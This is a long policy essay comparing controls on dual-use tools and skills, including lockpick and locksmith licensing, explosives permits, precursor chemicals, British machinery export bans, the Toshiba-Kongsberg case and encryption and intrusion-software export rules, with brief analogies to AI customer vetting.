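TOOOL's *Lockpicking Laws in the United States*, a guide from a club for people who pick locks as a hobby, says that merely owning lockpicks is very often legal in places where many people believe it is not, and that even police officers may get this wrong. Police may therefore question a hobbyist who has broken no law.

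An intent rule bars nobody in advance, so it does not shut out amateurs or newcomers. It also has no effect until the police find someone with the tool, so it works better against burglars, who have to be near the building, than against people who can attack from another country.

### The dispute over publishing weaknesses

Laws about tools don't settle who should know which locks are weak. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American who represented a New York lockmaker, came to London for the Great Exhibition and tried to open the best British locks. He opened a well-known Chubb model in under half an hour in front of witnesses. He then picked a lock that the Bramah company had displayed in its shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. This took him about fifty hours over more than two weeks. The arbitrators awarded him the prize, but the company protested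 that no burglar would have such favourable conditions.

The company's argument was reasonable, since a lock that takes an expert fifty hours to pick is still a good lock for most houses. Hobbs was also a competitor, and he soon opened his own lock business in London. But customers had bought both locks believing they were practically impossible to pick.

Newspapers and locksmiths argued over whether such demonstrations helped thieves. Charles Tomlinson, who drew heavily on Hobbs's material, answered in his *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). He wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than honest people could teach them. He argued that owners needed to know about a weakness because criminals would be the first to use it. He compared the fear of discussing locks to an earlier fear that exposing how dairies watered their milk would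 teach other dairies to do it. He thought the exposure had taught only the buyers, since the dairies already knew how.

Tomlinson's argument depends on criminals already knowing a lock's weakness, but his best example, the Bramah lock, fits it badly. If thieves had known how to open that lock, one of them could have claimed 200 guineas at any time in the previous decades. Tomlinson's argument better supports announcing that a lock can fail, because owners can act on that news without instructions and thieves gain little from it. Publishing the full method also helps thieves, although it lets other lockmakers check the claim and design something better.

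The same dispute arose in 2003, when Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, published *Cryptology and Physical Security*. The paper showed that in a building where each door has its own key and a master key opens them all, a person with one ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key. Many offices, schools and blocks of flats used such systems, so any tenant or employee might have what was needed.

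Many locksmiths were furious. Some told Blaze that the trade had known about the weakness for generations and had responsibly kept it quiet. They argued that publishing the method gave it to people who would never have found it. To fix the weakness, owners would also have to replace or rearrange every lock in the building, which many would not be able to afford.

Blaze thought the locksmiths' silence was worse because they had known about the problem for so long. They had kept selling these systems without warning the customers who relied on them. He believed that if someone had described the problem openly decades earlier, buyers would have demanded better designs. He also doubted that so many locksmiths had kept the secret from criminals.

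The locksmiths were right that publishing a flaw is more dangerous when repairs are slow, and replacing locks takes far longer than updating software. They wanted the trade to decide who should know about flaws, but that would have required a clearly defined trade. In most American states, nothing separated a locksmith from anyone else who bought the tools and asked colleagues for advice. Building owners, who had the most to lose, were also the least likely to hear about flaws.

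### What economists have found about licensing

Economists have mostly studied licensing as a remedy for customers' inability to tell good workers from bad. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) sets out the classic model. Suppose that three locksmiths do work worth $60, $100 and $140 to a customer, and that they could earn $50, $85 and $110 in other jobs. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay only the average value, $100. The best locksmith can earn more elsewhere and leaves. The average then falls to $80, so the middle one leaves too. Only the worst remains, doing work worth $10 more than the other job would pay. If a minimum standard keeps out the worst locksmith, customers will pay $120 and the other two will stay, doing work worth a total of $45 more than their other jobs would pay.

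In Leland's model, a minimum standard helps most where customers care a great deal about quality and good work costs little more to provide. It can do harm where many people would happily buy something cheaper. Leland also concluded that a profession allowed to choose its own standard might set it too high or too low, with too high more likely.

In the model in Carl Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986), training makes good work cheaper to produce, so a trained worker has less reason to cut corners when the customer is not looking. Compulsory training therefore raises quality, but it also raises prices. It benefits customers who value quality highly and hurts those who would have accepted a simpler job for less money.

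The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from childbirth. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson and colleagues compared maternal deaths before and after each change with deaths in places that had not yet made it. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by around 7 per cent. Deaths are a much more objective measure than customers' opinions, and the different dates make it less likely that a national improvement in medicine explains the result. But midwives' training varied enormously then, so a basic standard had a lot of room to help.

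Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), compared workers in occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing an occupation raised wages by about 15 per cent and cut employment by about 29 per cent. Customers valued the licensed work more, which made up for about 80 per cent of the higher prices they paid. After counting the time workers spent qualifying, Kleiner and Soltas estimated a net loss of 12 per cent of the value the occupation would otherwise have created. Some states license locksmiths and others do not, so the estimate is relevant to locksmithing, though it is an average across very different jobs.

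Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied plumbing, electrical work and other home services in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024). On the website they examined, workers could bid for jobs before the company had verified their licences. A worker's chance of being hired hardly changed once the verified licence appeared, which suggests that customers cared little about licences. Reviews and prices mattered a great deal. In states and trades with stricter licensing rules, customers had fewer workers to choose from and paid more, but they gave no better ratings and were no more likely to return. These customers had chosen to hire online, where reviews already provide some of the assurance that a licence would.

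John Barrios similarly found in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) that states that required an extra year of study for the full licence got fewer new accountants and no clear improvement in their quality.

Some states now ask for evidence before they license another trade. In Idaho, any group that wants a new licence must submit a draft law and outline its costs and benefits, according to the Idaho Legislature's *2026 Occupational and Professional Licensure Review Committee* (2026). Legislative staff verify the information, and a committee then makes a recommendation, which other lawmakers may ignore. The procedure at least lets people outside the trade check whether the proposed standard is worth having.

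### Poor work and deliberate misuse

No published study appears to have tested whether licensing locksmiths reduces burglary or fraud. Licensing spread from eight states in 2007 to 13 in 2025, which would allow a comparison like the one for midwives, but the result would probably be inconclusive. Most burglars force a door or window or enter through an unlocked one, so even if licensing stopped every crooked locksmith, the effect on a state's burglary figures would be hard to detect.

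The research on quality can't fill this gap. Customers complain when a bad plumber leaves a leak, but a locksmith who keeps a copy of a key may do flawless work, get a five-star review and burgle the house six months later. The customer may never connect the two events. Sometimes the victim is someone other than the customer, as when a locksmith opens a flat for the occupant's violent former partner. Kleiner and Soltas measure what customers will pay for licensed work, which doesn't account for harm to strangers.

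Training may even make misuse easier. In Shapiro's model it lowers the cost of doing a job well, and a locksmith's job includes opening locked doors without leaving a mark. An exam can keep out clumsy locksmiths, but a skilled thief can pass it, and a criminal record check finds only thieves who have already been convicted.

There is some evidence that employers trust the record check. In *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing* (2018), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found that licences narrowed the wage gap between black and white men, especially where the licence was closed to people with felony convictions. They argue that the licence proved a clean record to employers who would otherwise have guessed from race. This benefits honest workers, but it doesn't show how licence holders behave inside a customer's house.

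A licence can still discourage misuse by giving its holder something to lose. If licensing raises a locksmith's income, as it does on average in the occupations that Kleiner and Soltas studied, losing the licence is a costly punishment. How much this deters misuse depends on the chance of being caught. The customer records and sales receipts that California requires increase that chance more directly than its licence application form does, and a state could require both from every locksmith and seller without licensing anyone.

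## How explosives permits works

Explosives are much more tightly controlled than locksmiths' tools. Anyone in the United States who wants to blast rock must get federal permission before buying explosives, store them securely and keep a written record of how much comes in and goes out. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces these requirements under Title 27, Part 555 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

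### A quarry's first purchase

Under the rules in eCFR's *Licenses and Permits*, the government's online text, businesses that make, import or sell explosives need a licence, while those that only use them need a permit. A company that buys explosives in its own state no more than six times a year can get a limited permit, which costs $25 and lasts a year. A quarry company that does its own blasting every few weeks would buy too often for a limited permit, so it needs a user permit, which costs $100 and lasts three years.

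A company applying for an explosives permit must send the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) a photograph and fingerprints of each "responsible person", meaning anyone who can direct its policies on explosives. It must also name every employee who will handle explosives. ATF checks whether federal law bars any of these people from possessing explosives, on grounds that include a felony conviction or indictment, fugitive status and unlawful drug use. Unlike California's locksmith bureau, ATF does not have to consider whether a person's crime relates to the work. If ATF finds that someone is barred, the company must remove or reassign that person before it can get the permit.

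The company has 30 days to report a new employee who will handle explosives, so ATF's check may come after that person has started work. A new owner of the quarry cannot take over the old permit and has to apply for another.

ATF doesn't require anyone at the company to prove they know how to blast. The applicant only certifies that they understand the state and local laws on explosives, though many states license blasters separately. ATF pays much more attention to storage. Explosives must be kept in a magazine, a locked store built to resist theft and fire and set well back from houses and roads. The company needs a suitable magazine before it can get a permit, and an ATF investigator normally inspects it. ATF must decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application.

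ATF rarely refuses applicants at the inspection stage. Its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* records 920 inspections of applicants. ATF approved 723 and refused two, and the other 195 abandoned or withdrew their applications. Some of them presumably gave up once they realised they would fail, so the two refusals understate how many people the process stopped.

When the quarry orders explosives, it gives the seller a list of employees who may accept delivery. The seller may not hand explosives to anyone not on the list, and in most cases must first examine the recipient's identity document, according to CustomsMobile, which publishes a copy of the rules. The quarry then records the delivery and keeps a daily tally of what enters and leaves each magazine, so that if someone takes a box, the stock should no longer match the tally.

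A company must report a theft or loss of explosives to ATF and the local police within 24 hours of discovering it. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* counted six thefts from licensed businesses that year and 114 losses. Companies usually blamed the losses on poor record-keeping or explosives they could not recover after a misfire. They later accounted for everything missing in only 12 of the 120 cases. The report counts incidents rather than quantities, so a single theft could involve a few fireworks or a truckload of explosives.

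At the end of fiscal 2025, there were 8,955 active explosives licences and permits, of which 5,576 were user permits. ATF made 3,304 compliance inspections that year, enough to visit every holder about once every three years. Inspectors found no violations in five out of six inspections. The most common violation by far was a late or inaccurate daily tally, which inspectors cited 703 times, compared with 90 for unlawful storage.

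Only six inspections ended with a recommendation to revoke the licence. In another 331 cases the holder had surrendered the licence or gone out of business, and some of these holders may have done so to avoid a formal revocation. A holder who faces revocation can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court.

ATF now has fewer people to do this work. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2023* lists 862 industry investigators, and two years later the agency had 722. These investigators also inspect gun dealers.

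### Laws that followed explosions

The first modern explosives laws dealt mainly with accidents. In 1874 a barge carrying gunpowder blew up on the Regent's Canal in London, killing its crew and wrecking nearby houses. Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 required licences for factories and magazines and gave government inspectors the right to enter them. Few of its rules concerned buyers or what they meant to do, though one banned selling gunpowder to children who looked younger than thirteen.

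Parliament turned to the intent of people who possessed explosives after Irish republicans began bombing British cities in 1881. It passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single day in April 1883. The Act made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances unless the person could show a lawful purpose. It went further than modern American laws on burglars' tools, because the accused had to prove innocence. An honest quarry blaster could do so fairly easily, because the job was good evidence of a lawful purpose.

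Congress created the current American system in 1970, after a wave of political bombings. eCFR's *Introduction* to Part 555 traces the rules to Title XI of that year's Organized Crime Control Act. The law left a large gap, because people who bought explosives in their own state for their own use did not need a permit. They filled in a form when buying, and the seller had no practical way to check what they wrote about their criminal record.

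The Safe Explosives Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, closed most of this gap. From May 2003 these local buyers needed permits too, and ATF began checking employees as well as owners. Congress created the limited permit for people who buy occasionally, but just 20 of these permits were active in fiscal 2025. Occasional users may have found it simpler to hire a contractor.

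### Chemicals with everyday uses

Permits work less well for homemade explosives. Many of the chemicals used to make them, called precursors, also have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning or swimming pools, so fingerprinting everyone who buys them would be impractical.

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, killing 168 people. He and an accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought fertiliser for the bomb legally from a farm supplier, using a false name. They had also stolen blasting explosives from a quarry in Kansas, so the attack exposed weak controls on both materials.

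Congress eventually ordered a national register of people who bought and sold ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* would have required sellers to turn away buyers without a registration number or valid photo identification, and to keep records for two years. In 2018, more than twenty years after the Oklahoma City bombing, it was still only a proposal.

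Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a van bomb in Oslo in July 2011 and then 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. He had registered a farming business, which gave him a believable reason to order fertiliser in bulk. Norwegian customs officers had passed his name to the security service months earlier because of a small chemical purchase from Poland, but the service did not follow it up in time. Restricting fertiliser sales to farmers would not have stopped him, since he was one on paper, but investigating the Polish purchase might have.

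The European Union's current law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), replaced a weaker one from 2013. It bars members of the public from buying the most dangerous explosives precursors, but each country may license private buyers for some of them. Officials deciding on a licence consider the applicant's need for the chemical, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a safer product would do. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists at least 16 member states with a ban and eight with some form of licensing. Portugal licenses only one substance and Sweden four.

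Businesses don't need a licence, so the seller has to check them. According to a European Parliament summary, the seller must assess whether the intended use fits the customer's trade, and may refuse the sale if it has reasonable grounds for doubt. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, to a 24-hour national contact point, giving the police a chance to act before the customer tries another shop.

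A customer like Breivik could still avoid suspicion, because a farmer who orders fertiliser looks normal. Sellers also have to know which of their products are dangerous. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study for the US government by the country's leading scientific advisory body, found that many retailers may not know, and that online sellers never meet their customers and so miss behaviour that might seem suspicious in a shop.

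### The lapse of the American chemical programme

The United States concentrated on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required the riskiest of them to follow security standards and to have staff and some visitors checked against the terrorist watchlist. The programme covered more than 3,000 sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

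Congress let the country's mandatory chemical security programme expire in July 2023. Axios (2023) reported that the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The programme's roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary one. In an official statement four months later, *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, Murray wrote that the country had no mandatory chemical security programme for the first time in 15 years.

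The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Security* (2026) that the lapse was still causing problems three years later. Companies can improve their fences and locks, but they can't search the terrorist watchlist. Officials and industry representatives told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was their biggest difficulty. The number of federal staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and most on-site assessments stopped. GAO recommended a voluntary way for companies to have their staff checked, but DHS rejected the recommendation.

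The industry had wanted the programme to continue because only the government could check people against its secret files, although companies do sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. AI companies that vet their own customers face much the same limit, since they have no right to search such files either.

### Effects on bombings

The National Academies compared four ways of controlling sales of explosives precursors to private buyers: a ban, a licence, a register of purchases like pharmacists' old poison books, and more training and reporting without new restrictions. No option was clearly best. The stricter ones might keep more chemicals from attackers, but they would also stop more legitimate sales and might push attackers towards other methods. The comparison was qualitative, and the National Academies recommended a much more detailed analysis before the government chose.

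It did find that controlling one chemical at a time works badly. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted particular chemicals, the Provisional IRA switched to others and did as much damage as before. The proposed American fertiliser register had the same weakness.

Early evidence from Europe was more encouraging. The National Academies reported that the first EU rules had reduced the amount of precursors on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents, while placing some burden on businesses and users. But after those rules took effect, terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017 and Lyon in 2019. The attacks show that determined people could still get what they needed, but not how many others tried and failed. The European Commission was still evaluating the 2019 law in November 2025.

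The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Explosives incidents reported to or investigated by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco* (1996) shows that thefts of explosives in the United States fell from 327 in 1976 to 97 in 1995, while bombings rose from 870 to 1,562. Better storage may well have reduced thefts, but bombers evidently did not depend on stolen explosives.

ATF counted 254 bombings in 2025, 15 per cent fewer than the year before. That figure is not directly comparable with those from the 1990s because the definitions have changed. State and local agencies also choose whether to report, and the number taking part varies. ATF's *2018 Explosives Incident Report* drew on 2,764 partner agencies, and the *2020 Explosives Incident Report* on 2,332. ATF acknowledges that reduced reporting may be one reason its count of all explosives incidents fell in 2025.

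ATF's main database lists the principal material in 1,076 explosions, including accidents, between 2021 and 2025. Fireworks and similar products account for 362. Typical quarry supplies (dynamite, blasting agents, cast explosives and detonating cord) together account for nine. The material was unknown in another 415 cases, so the true number for quarry supplies could be higher.

Permits probably deserve some credit for this. But fireworks are also much easier to buy, and many people who set them off criminally would never have wanted dynamite. A control can still save lives without preventing any attacks if it leaves attackers with weaker materials, although the Northern Irish case shows that the replacement is not always weaker.

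### Fake companies and real licences

A licensing office can follow its rules and still approve the wrong person. No public test of the explosives system shows how often this happens, but GAO has repeatedly tested a similar system for radioactive sources. Hospitals use these sources to treat cancer and builders use them to inspect welds, but a terrorist could spread the radioactive material with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 39 states license the people who may hold these sources.

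In 2007, GAO investigators obtained a genuine licence for a fictitious company, and sellers agreed to supply it with a dangerous quantity of material. GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes a 2016 test in which the agency tried again with three fictitious companies. Officials rejected two of them, but the third got a licence, and sellers again agreed to supply it.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a test that went further, in which investigators bypassed the licensing office altogether. Two sellers accepted forged licences and shipped radioactive material to fake companies. The investigators refused the deliveries, and the material was returned safely. Careful vetting of applicants can't prevent this kind of fraud if sellers don't have to check with officials that a licence is real.

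GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to check such licences with the regulator. The NRC preferred to continue with a rule it had begun drafting in December 2021, and later wrote in a letter that its commissioners were still considering a draft. Fifteen years after the first test, the NRC had still not fixed a weakness that investigators had shown it more than once. But the public knows about the weakness only because Congress has an independent office that can test public regulators and publish the results. A private vendor can hire people to test its vetting, but usually nobody can make it disclose what they find.

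### What makes the permits enforceable

Permits are enforceable partly because explosives are physical things. Makers must mark their products with their name and the place, date and shift of manufacture, which helps police trace any explosives they recover. An inspector can count the boxes in a magazine and compare the count with the company's records.

The trade is also small enough to supervise. About 3,400 licensed makers, importers and dealers supply the whole country. In fiscal 2025 ATF made more than one inspection for every three explosives licences and permits, but only about one for every fifteen gun licences. Precursors are much harder to police because farm suppliers, hardware shops and online sellers all stock them.

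Receiving explosives without a required permit, or knowingly selling them to someone who lacks one, can bring up to ten years in prison. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to follow the rules even when an inspector is unlikely to visit.

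## Export controls on machines, skilled workers and hacking tools

A government can send an inspector to count the boxes of explosives at a quarry, but it can rarely check goods once they have gone abroad, so it tries to judge the buyer before the goods leave. Governments have used export controls to do this for machine tools, encryption software and programs that break into computers. Britain went further and tried to keep its skilled workers from leaving.

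### How an export licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of most dual-use goods, software and technology. An exporter first has to work out whether the rules apply. BIS's *Part 734* sets out their scope and states that someone whose item and activity both fall outside it has no obligations under the rules. Most material that anyone can freely obtain, such as a published article or a free download, is outside the scope.

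If the rules apply, the exporter looks for the item on a control list, which describes products by what they can do. Which entry covers a machine tool, for example, may depend on how many axes it can cut along at once. Each entry gives the reasons for the control, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons. Exporters normally classify their own products, so a mistake or a lie at this stage can keep officials from seeing the sale.

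The application names the item, the buyer, the final user and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, before deciding. Checking the final user is difficult because most of the evidence is abroad. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes two methods that Western governments used during the Cold War. In one, the buyer declared what the goods were for and promised not to pass them to a forbidden country. In the other, the buyer's government certified the import and later confirmed delivery. BIS can also send officials to visit a buyer, and it can attach conditions to a licence, such as a limit on who may use the equipment. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

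An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled drawings to a colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the drawings to the colleague's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule exempts citizens, permanent residents and some protected people, such as refugees. Universities and technology companies are among those that typically apply for licences to share controlled technology in this way.

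An employer that shares technical drawings with a foreign employee needs a licence only if it would need one to send them to that employee's home country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, the home country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

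Nationality is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular engineer will misuse the drawings. The US government still relied on it in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

### Britain's bans on emigrants and machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial skills at home. Parliament banned the export of stocking-knitting frames in 1696. Then the financier John Law recruited 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to work in France, and an Act of 1718 made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad. Later Acts covered textile machinery and equipment for other trades, including metalworking, glass and pottery. According to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*, laws of 1774 forbade textile workers to travel to America and banned the export of plans as well as machines.

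A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned recruiters that they would forfeit £500 and spend a year in prison for each worker they enticed abroad. The penalty for a second offence was £1,000 and two years in prison. Workers who emigrated could lose their nationality and property.

Port officials had trouble telling a skilled artisan from a labourer, and some emigrants lied. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study of the Board of Trade's efforts to enforce the bans, quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck in Boston to his mother. Customs officers there had asked how he got out of England with his cutlery tools without swearing a false oath. He replied with a joke from the poet Samuel Butler, that whoever imposes an oath makes it.

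Samuel Slater was the most famous of these emigrants. He had apprenticed in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton by water power. Slater memorized the designs and sailed for New York in 1789, reportedly posing as a farm worker. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, owned spinning machines that local mechanics had copied from Arkwright's, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them with local help and had them spinning by the end of 1790.

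Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, about 21 years before Americans could use it successfully. The ban caused only part of this delay. Brown's failed machines show that the designs had already leaked, and that he lacked someone who knew how to build and run them. The law was right to concentrate on people like Slater, but to work it had to stop every one of them. Historians have traced about a thousand British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France alone between 1710 and 1800.

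The French ironmaster Georges Dufaud depended on such workers too. He visited ironworks in South Wales in 1817 and learned how they operated, but still had to hire about fifty British workers over the following years, while the ban was in force. His son complained that they were expensive and not the best. When French officials asked in 1829 whether Frenchmen could become as good, Dufaud said that those who learned the work as children would, but the men he had trained in their twenties had not.

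The emigration ban may have kept some skills abroad. William Huskisson, president of the Board of Trade, told Parliament in 1824 that many artisans would have come home when foreign trade was poor, but believed the law had made them outlaws. Parliament repealed the emigration ban that June but kept the ban on exporting many machines because textile manufacturers feared foreign competition. Manchester's machine-makers thought no single emigrant could reproduce a machine that took several specialised trades to build. The MP Joseph Hume expected new machine tools to let Paris build the same machines anyway.

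From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of banned machines case by case. By 1843 it had received 2,098 applications and refused about a tenth. It usually approved machines for places such as India and Egypt, which manufacturers did not fear as competitors, and was much stricter about Europe and the United States. Applicants could not always predict its decisions, and some hired a well-connected friend to handle their case.

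Refusing an export licence didn't always keep a machine in Britain. The MP Mark Philips gave examples of evasion in an 1841 debate (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*). One exporter had shipped 500 "spiral cutters", parts of a machine for finishing woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters". Another told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave within 24 hours whether or not he got a licence. According to the machine-makers' figures, which Philips read out, smuggling the machinery for a complete cotton mill cost an average of 25 per cent of its value.

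The ban therefore worked like a tax on foreign mill owners. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons*, William Gladstone, who moved the ban's repeal in 1843 as president of the Board of Trade, estimated that legal exports would make machinery only 5 to 10 per cent cheaper for foreign manufacturers, after carriage and import duties. Machinery accounted for about 5 per cent of the value of the goods it made, so repeal would reduce the cost of those goods by at most half of one per cent.

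Customs officers could do little to stop the smuggling. Exporters sent machines out in pieces, and when officers seized some of the parts, nobody else wanted them, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them. An opponent of repeal replied that the government could enforce the law if it made manufacturers report every machine they built, since their workmen always knew which ones were for export. Parliament never tried his plan, which resembled the tallies that American explosives users keep today.

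Gladstone and the machine-makers wanted repeal, so their figures probably overstate their case, but the growth of a rival industry in Belgium supports it. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, an exceptional year, and Gladstone had recently met an Italian buyer who ordered from Belgium because of the British ban. The mathematician Charles Babbage argued in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the policy sacrificed the makers of machines for the imagined benefit of their users. Under the licensing system, the Board of Trade had considered which manufacturers might face competition, which comes close to regulatory capture.

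### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

During the Cold War, the United States and its main allies coordinated their controls on sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Wrubel describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, with a permanent staff of about a dozen and no power to punish a member. Each government decided which sales to submit for approval. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. French exporters had already sold comparable machines there without asking CoCom, though France never admitted this. CoCom rejected Cyril Bath's application, so the company lost the sale because it had followed the rules.

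In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, because a spy ring had told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell four suitable milling machines for about $17 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the machines as two storeys high and able to cut along nine axes at once.

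CoCom's rules barred exports of machines with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them and told its own government a similar story. A second shipment of four smaller machines, worth $10.7 million, left Japan as "drilling machines", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. Japan had about 40 export monitors at the time, and none of its inspectors noticed that the exported machines did not match the permit.

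The government also relied on the seller when it investigated. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported the sale, and the ministry opened an inquiry in 1986. Toshiba Machine's staff destroyed documents and lied, and the ministry closed the case. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an insider's account, records that the US government brought Japan better intelligence in December 1986, and that Japan rejected it based on information from Toshiba. Japan admitted the violations only after American newspapers reported them in 1987.

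By then, Japan's three-year time limit had expired, so nobody could be prosecuted for selling the machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that a court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives for later supplying parts and software. Japan also banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost it over $100 million in business.

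That was several times the roughly $28 million that the two deals had brought in. But a company that put its chance of being caught below about one in four would still expect to profit, leaving aside damage to its reputation. Western navies bore the cost of quieter Soviet submarines, so it did not enter the company's accounts. Public ownership did not prevent the deals either, since the Norwegian state owned Kongsberg.

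Some Toshiba employees excused the sale by saying other countries were cheating too. They had seen a French machine milling a propeller in the Leningrad factory. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, American officials said the French equipment had been there first, but the submarines became quiet only after the Japanese machines arrived.

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. If so, CoCom's ban could have delayed the Soviets by that long had the sellers obeyed it. The estimate is hard to trust because, according to the CIA account, many people in the Defense Department used the case to argue for much more money for submarines, and Wrubel notes that the Soviets were also making progress on their own. Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

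### Encryption and code as speech

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a State Department license. Companies could easily get permission only for weak products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for ordinary computers to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computers for eight days to crack a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in this way. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so no one could come close to trying them all for the American version, which used 128-bit keys.

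Software could leave the country without being physically shipped. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread overseas. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. In 1994 the government allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several encryption programs, but refused to let the engineer Phil Karn export the same code on a disk. PGP's supporters later shipped its code to Europe as printed books and scanned it back into a computer.

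In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the US government after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. Bernstein argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish it was a form of censorship. A district court agreed with him that code is speech.

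In 1999 an appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not provide for court review. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason. The cases therefore make it risky for the US government to require permission to publish code, but they do not settle whether it could do so for a program that causes serious harm.

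In January 2000 the government let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code online as long as they told the government where to find it.

By then the controls protected little. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The rules did delay the spread of strong encryption in everyday software, perhaps by several years, and intelligence agencies probably read more foreign messages in that time. But the rules also weakened security for ordinary users, even after they were lifted. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

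### The dispute over intrusion software

CoCom ended in 1994, and a looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced it two years later. Its members agree on common control lists, but each writes its own law. In December 2013 they added to the lists tools for "intrusion software", programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run an attacker's instructions. France and Britain had proposed the new surveillance controls, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. Privacy advocates supported the controls because spyware firms were selling to repressive governments.

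Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to restrict the systems that deliver and run intrusion software and to leave exploits unrestricted. The controls therefore did not cover intrusion software itself, but they did cover technology for developing it. A researcher who explains to a foreign company how to exploit a flaw in its product may be transferring that technology.

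BIS proposed American rules in 2015, and many security researchers objected. They pointed out that the rules would cover demonstration exploits and programs that search for flaws automatically, both of which defenders use, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reported. Under the deemed-export rule, a company with foreign staff might also have needed a licence to discuss a flaw in its own office. Licensing delays were another serious concern because they could give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before a company repaired it.

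The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal and promised to seek the removal of the controls. This was awkward because, according to a participant's account in The Hill, the other 40 members had already put the controls into national law. American negotiators, with help from technical experts, eventually won exemptions instead.

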